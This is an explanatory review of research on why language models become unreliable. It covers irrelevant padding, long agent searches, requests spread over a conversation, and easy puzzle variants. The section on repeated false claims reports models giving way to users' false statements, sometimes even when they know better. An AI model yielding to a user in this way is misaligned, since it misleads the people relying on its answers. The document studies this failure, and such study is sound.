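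- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.
- GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.
- SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts.

The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from each of the other benchmarks. Eight models answered every question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, twice for each passage. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, or used the lowest setting where that was impossible.

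The change for each question is its success rate with padding minus its success rate without it. Instability is the average size of these changes, regardless of sign. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in success rate among the 10% of questions that padding harmed most.

Suppose padding raises a model's success rate on one of ten test questions from 0.5 to 0.9, lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.5, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The mean change is (0.4 − 0.4)/10 = 0, so the model looks perfectly robust by that measure. Its instability, the mean absolute change, is (0.4 + 0.4)/10 = 0.08. Its worst-tail degradation, the drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, is 0.4, because that tenth is a single question.

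Both measures would usually be above zero even if padding had no effect, because a model's success rate varies from one set of 20 runs to the next. To estimate this noise, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of results from the unpadded runs and compared them as if one had come from padded questions. They subtracted the average result from each measure. This removed 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability measured for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro.

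The table gives the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. Apart from the starting accuracy, all figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without padding (%) | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
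| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Across the four benchmarks, average accuracy changed by less than 1 point in 21 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models running without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9, and its worst-tail degradation ranged from 4.3 to 12.2.

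On GPQA Diamond, Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 53.2 points, the largest such drop of any model. That tenth contains only 19 questions, so the figure is uncertain. As a check, the researchers picked out the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the loss in the other half, which was 61.7 points (95% interval 40.0 to 74.8). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 on the same benchmark, but much of this was improvement, and its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

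When the researchers had GPT-5.5 classify GPT-5.4's errors, they found that meaningless padding, oddly, sometimes helped by stopping the model from answering a question other than the one asked. Most of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while nearly all of those on SimpleQA were false facts. These categories describe how the answers changed, but they don't explain why random letters changed them.

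Padding affected different questions in different models. The average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise can't account for this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable from one half of its runs to the other. A developer therefore can't use one list of fragile questions to test every model. Questions on which a model was already inconsistent tended to change more, but that inconsistency didn't predict whether padding would help or hurt.

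Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. More padding generally made it worse, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. The affected questions also changed with the length of the padding. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so a test with short padding would reveal little about which answers long padding might change.

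Training can raise a model's average score while making its answers less stable. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of its training. Teaching the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer raised its score on MMLU but made its answers more sensitive to padding. Two other open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, were also less stable after this kind of training.

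### Searches that end too early

An agent produces much of the irrelevant text in its own context, because every search adds results, even when it found nothing useful. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, using difficult questions that can take dozens of searches to answer.

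As the searches grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain, often long before they reached their context limit. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways. Agents stopped early even on questions they solved in most other attempts, so some of these searches could probably have succeeded.

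Harder questions lead to longer searches, so length alone might not be responsible. Among searches of similar length, those with more failed steps were generally more likely to end early. Telling the agent to keep searching made almost no difference, lowering GLM-4.7's rate from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing what remained in the context worked better. The researchers tried seven ways of managing context, which summarise earlier work, delete old search results, or give parts of the task to sub-agents that report back only their conclusions. The table shows how three of them changed Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp. The "confident but wrong" column is 100% minus the other outcomes.

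| Method | Correct (%) | Gave up or unsure and wrong (%) | Ran out of turns or room (%) | Confident but wrong (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 21.7 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 13.0 | 57.7 |
| Delete old results | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 40.8 |
| Use sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 9.2 | 57.4 |

All three methods raised accuracy, but the agent also made two to three times as many tool calls (requests to search or open pages). Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra searching that a shorter context makes possible. Deleting old results also raised the share of confident wrong answers from about 12% to 19%, which could outweigh the gain in accuracy for a user who can't check the answers.

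The best method depended on the model. Sub-agents worked best overall for Qwen3.5 but were among the worst options for GLM-4.7, which did better with summaries or deleting all but the latest results. Another approach is to run the same search eight times and ignore the attempts that end in doubt. Compared with choosing from all eight, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points on average without changing the context.

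Cutting an agent's history can also make it less reliable. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models tasks such as updating several account balances one step at a time. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% when the models had the full history, and by about 50% when they had a shortened history and a running record of the current state. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were old, but the result is a useful warning. An agent can often discard old search results, but it may need every earlier transaction if it is keeping accounts.

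### Filtering, restating and reasoning

Gao and colleagues found that removing distractors, the misleading parts of a document, had a clear benefit only when almost none remained. At 27,000 tokens, models did better with 3% distractors than with 97%, but at 47,000 tokens they did about as well with 44% as with 56%. This suggests that a search tool should return fewer, more relevant passages in the first place, though a stricter search may miss the passage with the answer.

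A model can also select the relevant text itself. Du and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant evidence, then gave them only that copy and the question in a fresh context. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding, so part of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test with longer sets of documents.

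This method relies on the model copying everything it needs. If the model leaves out an exception on page 40 of a lease, the new context won't include it, and the final answer may look well supported but be wrong. The method therefore suits questions with a few clearly relevant passages better than questions about a whole document.

More reasoning also makes answers steadier. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps less when a model misremembers a fact. Switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort improved results substantially, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, calculation errors mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied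 the wrong rule.

Padding can also shorten a model's reasoning. At its highest effort setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens per question without padding and 1,631 with it. GPT-5.4, however, wrote slightly more with padding.

### Artificial padding and real documents

Researchers put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of a question, which nobody does in ordinary use. Such text can't contain a clue or a plausible wrong answer, so the cause of any change in the model's answers is clearer. The risk is that models respond to the strangeness of the text, as they may with long runs of spaces.

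Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.4 random web pages or a series of earlier questions and answers instead. Individual results still changed in both directions. The earlier questions and answers caused more instability than the invented words did, possibly because they looked more like the task itself. (Conversations in which a user adds to the same request over several messages raise other problems, which the next section covers.)

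Real documents may cause smaller average losses than artificial tests suggest. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about reports, papers, manuals and other long documents. Models received the right document alone or with two or four others, either on the same topic or chosen at random. The typical input grew from about 35 pages to more than 120.

GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 76.3% with the right document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four similar ones. Grok 4.3 scored 74.4%, 70.7% and 68.2% in the same three conditions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never lost more than 2.2 points. Similar documents reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than random ones did, but the evidence for this effect in the other two models is weaker.

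These losses are far smaller than in Liu's experiment, partly because MUDDLE removed documents that seemed to contain the answer. Real collections are often less tidy. A company's files may include an old policy alongside the current one, or three drafts of the same contract, and the model has to work out which applies. MUDDLE also ran each question only once per condition and reported averages, so its results don't show how often irrelevant documents changed an individual answer.

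## Why do models lose their way when a request unfolds over a conversation?

People rarely state everything they need in one message. Someone might ask for a hotel in Rome, then mention that they are bringing a dog, and give a budget only after seeing suggestions. The model may guess the missing details in its early replies, and those guesses stay in its context. Most benchmarks miss this problem because they give the model the whole task at the start.

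In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that models scored 39% lower on average when a task's details arrived one message at a time than when the same details arrived all at once. Most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

### Splitting a request into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* splits each complete instruction taken from existing benchmarks into pieces that together contain the same information. An early version of the paper (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) illustrates this with a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the problem asks how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

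The split version has five pieces. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given everything except the melting would reasonably answer three hours, and would then have to change its answer.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request, and after each reply it picks the one that fits best, rewords it slightly and sends it. The model being tested isn't told that more details are coming. Whenever a reply contains an answer, the software scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, so the model gets several chances. The researchers read several hundred of these conversations and found that mistakes by the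 simulation had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

As a control, the models also received all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. Their scores averaged 95% of those on the original instructions, so splitting and rewording the instructions lowered scores only slightly by itself.

The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each instruction in each format. In total, it included more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

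| Task | Complete instruction | Bulleted list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative loss, not a loss of 39 points. GPT-4.1 kept 75% of its score on Python functions and 49% on database queries. Across the six tasks, it kept 62% on average, a loss of 38%. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest.

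### Good runs and bad runs

To find out what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is roughly how well the model does in a good run. They defined unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good runs and bad ones. They averaged both figures over the instructions.

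When GPT-4.1 received its instructions one piece at a time instead of all at once, its aptitude fell from 82 to 71. Its 10th-percentile score fell much further, from 68 to 24, so its unreliability, the gap between the two scores, rose from 14 to 47. Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

Suppose a model's success rate on pass-or-fail tasks drops from 100% to 60%. If the model always fails the same four tasks in ten, its average aptitude falls to 60 and its unreliability stays at zero. If it instead succeeds in six runs out of ten on every task, its aptitude stays at 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. The results look more like the second case. The models could usually still do the task, but a user couldn't count on them to do it in any one conversation.

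The small drop in aptitude doesn't rule out a large drop in how often models succeed, though. On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so the score barely changes when a model goes from succeeding nearly always to succeeding occasionally.

Lowering the temperature made models more reliable when instructions were complete, but helped little when they were split across turns. Unreliability with split instructions was still about 30 points at a temperature of zero. A slight difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

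Revealing one small fact per message may seem unrealistic, so the researchers also split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Splitting them into just two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points. The researchers conclude that splitting them further makes little difference, which fits the results for GPT-4o-mini better than those for GPT-4o, whose unreliability reached 71 points with eight pieces.

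### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the bulleted list, while the original 39% was relative to the complete instruction, which gave slightly higher scores than the list did.

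Li, Li and colleagues ran the six tasks on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, followed by Grok 4.5 with 16.4. GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have shown which model loses least in a conversation. These losses aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues scored only the final reply.

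### Early guesses

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too soon. If the user has asked only when Jay will be ready, a model may assume a number of snowballs and a speed, and calculate a time. When the user gives the real figures, the model often revises its old answer instead of starting again, and keeps some of its assumptions. Answers also get longer as the conversation goes on. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can then confuse with what the user asked for. This may be why reasoning didn't help, since the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between.

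These patterns don't prove that the model's earlier replies cause its later mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this directly by editing finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again.

On the four pass-or-fail tasks, removing the models' earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) but caused 195 of the 1,329 successful ones (15%) to fail. The average score over all six tasks rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22 points on tool-calling but fell by 13 on Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies.

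The edited conversations were also shorter, which could have helped. To check this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations they compared, the gain was 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, so the content of the earlier replies mattered, not their length.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most individual replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. That figure probably exaggerates the harm the replies did, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and a few would have done better on a second try anyway. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A model's own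 replies seem to be one cause of the problem, but deleting them all is a crude remedy.

### Restating the request

If models simply lose track of what the user has told them, reminders should help. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, the user sends a final message saying that the earlier answers were wrong and repeating every piece of the request. In the other, each message repeats all the earlier pieces before adding a new one.

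Both raised scores, but neither brought them up to the level of the single bulleted list. With the final reminder, the model has the whole list, as in the control, and the main difference is the conversation above it. The remaining gap in scores is therefore further evidence that earlier replies get in the way. This method is also hard to use because the software can't identify the user's last message in advance. Repeating everything each time avoids that problem and improved results by 15 to 20%. Warning the model that details might arrive over several messages improved them by only about 1%.

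The researchers advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong. Users can first ask the model to collect all their requirements into one instruction, which they then check and paste into the new conversation.

Merging the conversation back into one question can also help systems that look up documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some of these systems did worse as soon as a question became a series of clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several messages. With some search methods, merging closed the gap completely. The problem isn't inevitable, since at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance without this help.

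### Do models fail, or do users leave too much out?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models lose their way partly because they and their users misunderstand each other. Developers train models to be helpful, and users tend to dislike being asked many questions, so it makes sense for a model to guess what a typical person would want and offer a provisional answer. This approach fails when the particular user wants something else.

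They separate understanding a request from carrying it out. If a misunderstood request never leads to a correct answer, then:

chance of a correct answer = chance of understanding the request × chance of solving it once understood

GPT-5.2 averaged 91% on four tasks when given complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions were split across a conversation. If it still solves 91% of the requests it understands, it understood only about 53% of the split ones.

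To help the model understand the request, the researchers added a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator follows a few general rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. One rule is to take facts only from the user and ignore the first model's replies.

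| Model | Complete instruction | One piece at a time | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about 60% of the lost points. A memory tool that stores facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

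Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the user has left out information that no model could recover. That is true early in these conversations, but by the end the user has supplied everything. Models do well when they get the same pieces as a list, and the mediator has only the conversation and some general rules to work from. The mediator may help largely because it keeps the first model from seeing its own earlier guesses.

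Their criticism of the simulated user is stronger. If a model answered that Jay needs three hours, a real person might object that the answer left out the melting. The simulated user just sends the next piece, which the model may treat as a sign that its answer was fine. Laban and colleagues think their test is, if anything, too easy, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand terms and sometimes never give all the details. Both points are plausible, and only experiments with real users could show which matters more.

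Corrections from users might not be enough to fix a model's mistakes. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied how models respond when a user challenges their answers to maths questions. Some models rarely accepted even valid corrections, while others readily gave up correct answers.

### Training models to wait

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides evidence that training can close much of the gap. The paper covers five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all of which had lost at least 31% of their performance when instructions came in pieces.

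The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to hold off on answering while details are missing, to ask for the ones it can identify, and to answer once it has everything. After this stage it tends to hold off too much. In the second stage, the original model answers the bulleted list, while the model in training sees the same pieces spread over a conversation that includes its own replies. The training moves the latter model's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the original's. No stronger model has to supply the answers, because the original already does well when it gets everything at once.

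On school maths, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original score on the list, and their conversations used up to 33% fewer tokens. With a little extra training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool-calling.

But the training conversations came from the same splitting procedure as the test, and they always ended with complete information. A person who asks for help with a speech may never supply every detail, and a model that keeps waiting for the missing ones would be annoying to use. The results show that small models can learn to handle this kind of conversation, but they don't yet show that the models can judge when a real user has said enough.

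### Repeated false claims

A conversation can also go wrong when the user keeps saying something false. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this by writing 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeating each one 50 times in a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their *Scientific Reports* study in detail.

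All seven models the researchers tested are now old. GPT-3.5, the oldest, accepted 3 of the false claims the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. It accepted the claim in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.08%, or four replies, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, stayed below 1.5%. These rates may be slightly too high because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the claim but made some other serious error.

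In 34 of the 100 conversations, GPT-3.5 went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim, Financial Express reports. In Kelley's *Study*, the university's announcement, senior researcher Marvin Slepian says that these faults remain unfixed after three years. But the study's own figures suggest that repetition alone had much less effect on later models.

Arguing had a different effect from repeating. The researchers wrote 33 prompts that began with mild disagreement and ended in insults. Most models accepted false claims less often under this pressure. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, according to Inc. Russia, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%. But DeepSeek-R1 often replied with sarcasm, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether it really agreed.

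Models may hold out better here because most of the claims contradict well-known facts. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder exam questions of MMLU-Pro was only 27% after sustained attempts to mislead it. Models sometimes give way even when they know the answer. In an experiment that one of the researchers describes in Stuff (2026), models made up false statements about films and books, identified them as false in a separate conversation, and sometimes accepted them anyway when a user pressed the point. Developers can't fix this by making models more stubborn, because users' objections are sometimes right.

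## Why do models that solve hard problems fail on easy variants?

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) mentions the result as a sign that language models can solve problems unlike those they trained on. But in the paper's own experiment, two strong 2026 models failed almost every time at a mechanical logic exercise once it got long enough.

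Solving a hard problem is a much less reliable sign that a model can solve easy ones than it is for a student. Still, problems that people find harder also tend to be harder for models. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance over 19 combinations of task and language. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready* (2026), AI systems made more mistakes on questions about the EU's AI Act that a human annotator had found harder.

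How hard people find a group of questions roughly predicts a model's average performance on them, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular one right. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a short-answer question and how well models marked it. People tend to disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, while models can have trouble with children's spelling. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the study did not identify a single cause.

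### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The clearest way to study this is to take one easy problem and change only details that don't matter. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a family puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters each brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

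The researchers made four versions of the problem with different numbers, none above 7, and gave each one to the models at least 30 times per prompt type. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, whether the prompt encouraged careful thought or asked for only the number. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

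GPT-4's average of 48% hides a pattern like that of the patchy model described earlier. Taking a vote over repeated answers can make such a model less accurate. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of runs and the same wrong answer in 70%, a vote over many runs will almost always pick the wrong one. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer on low-scoring versions was wrong. The models often defended it with a confident, plausible explanation.

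The models could handle family relations and add small numbers. The researchers tested this by keeping the problem's first sentence and asking instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. But the models didn't reliably combine these steps when the question required looking at the family from the brother's side.

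Reasoning models did much better, but not consistently. The researchers tested them on newer variants that were less likely to be in the training data. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and adds a sentence to rule out other readings. The table compares scores on this variant with those on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a difficult competition for US high school students.

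| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Friends puzzle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B beat s1.1-32B on both mathematics tests but failed the friends puzzle almost every time. A score that close to zero suggests that it consistently misread the question, since occasional errors would leave more correct answers. DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied widely when the numbers in the puzzle changed. The scores of two closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied only a little and averaged above 70% over three variants, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that they were trained on similar puzzles.

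The study shows that a model can score above 90% on competition-style mathematics and still be unreliable on a question most adults would find easy. It covers only a few closely related puzzles, and its newest models date from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how often current models fail this way.

### Sixty million questions about small sets

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, tested an even simpler task, deciding whether an item is in a short list. A typical question is whether the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". They started from 22 sets of four words or numbers and varied the order of the items, the wording and the punctuation. Some prompts used plain English and others short Python programs. Seven open models each answered about 8.7 million questions.

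Average accuracy was 98.6%, but the models still gave roughly 800,000 wrong answers. More than half came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, while Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.9% of the time. But larger models also made some strange mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain "East", but got the same question wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

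For a few percent of the questions, the answer depended on the order of the items. The researchers stress that this is well above the overall error rate, but that isn't surprising, because each question appeared in 6 or 24 orders and counted as inconsistent if even one answer differed. The kinds of mistakes are more informative. In one test, the researchers removed an item from a set and asked whether the set contained it. Five of the seven models wrongly answered yes more often for the missing item than for an unrelated one. For example, a model given a set of three card suits might wrongly answer that it contains the fourth.

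The models also had different weaknesses, with some doing better when the set came before the question and others when it came after. As with the padded questions discussed earlier, a list of one model's failures would help little in testing another.

None of the seven models was a reasoning model, and every prompt told the model to answer in one word, so it could not write out a check of each item. The results are good evidence about quick answers from older open models, but they only weakly support conclusions about current models that write out their reasoning.

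### Leaked questions, rare tasks and shortcuts

Large models train on much of the public web, which includes many test questions and their answers. A model can learn the answer to a leaked question without learning to solve others like it, and its test score will then be too high. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that this happened with their own puzzle, which they published in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved all four versions nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob.

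To see whether leaked questions could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still failed the one with both children. This shows that leakage can have the same effect, but it doesn't establish that leakage explains Claude's results. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data, and the unpublished version may have been harder for Claude for some other reason.

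Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Thinking* that human contestants did better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than on AIME 2024, while the models tested in the paper did worse. This may be because the 2025 questions were newer, so the models were less likely to have seen them.

Models may also struggle with tasks that are rare in their training data, even short ones. Shojaee and colleagues compared two classic puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which can be solved in 31 moves, but failed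 River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which can be solved in 11.

The researchers suggest that the model had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this kind because such puzzles are scarce on the web. They couldn't check this without access to the training data. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) suggests instead that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while some other puzzles require a search through many possible moves.

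Later results fit Lawsen's explanation better. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably get 100 pairs across the river when the boat held four, but had trouble with four or five pairs when it held three. Written-out solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare. The smaller boat leaves far fewer safe sequences of moves, and this seems to matter more than the puzzle's size or how common its written solutions are. Uneven exposure is still a plausible cause of some failures, but this example doesn't establish it.

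The third mechanism is the shortcut, where a model relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer instead of on the meaning of the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies one such feature, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. A model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" might learn that this order of adverbs, verbs and names calls for a country. One model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the pattern but makes no sense.

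In one study's main experiment, researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the words or the pattern in the prompts. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the original wording. When antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt but kept the grammar, it still gave the original answer 93% of the time. When the prompt kept its meaning but used the pattern of a different type of fact, accuracy fell to 40%.

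The nonsense example, also featured in Zewe's MIT News article, is less typical than it looks. When random words filled the right grammatical places, the models gave the original answer in only 13 to 24% of cases. The antonyms are better evidence. A learned association between Paris and France might partly explain why a model still answers "France" there, but it probably doesn't explain why changing the grammar lowered accuracy so much.

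The training data in this experiment paired each pattern with a single type of fact, which made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. The researchers therefore also tested existing models on tasks such as judging whether a message is positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o was 69% accurate on familiar patterns and 36% accurate on unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which would produce some gap even without a grammatical shortcut. They also couldn't confirm what GPT-4o had trained on, and they tested no reasoning models. The experiment shows convincingly that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often it misleads the models people use now.

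### The dispute over puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a much larger argument in June 2025. They tested reasoning models and ordinary models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, with 25 runs at each size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

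Two other findings seemed to point to a deep limitation. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. And when the researchers put the full solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models can't follow logical steps dependably and may face fundamental barriers.

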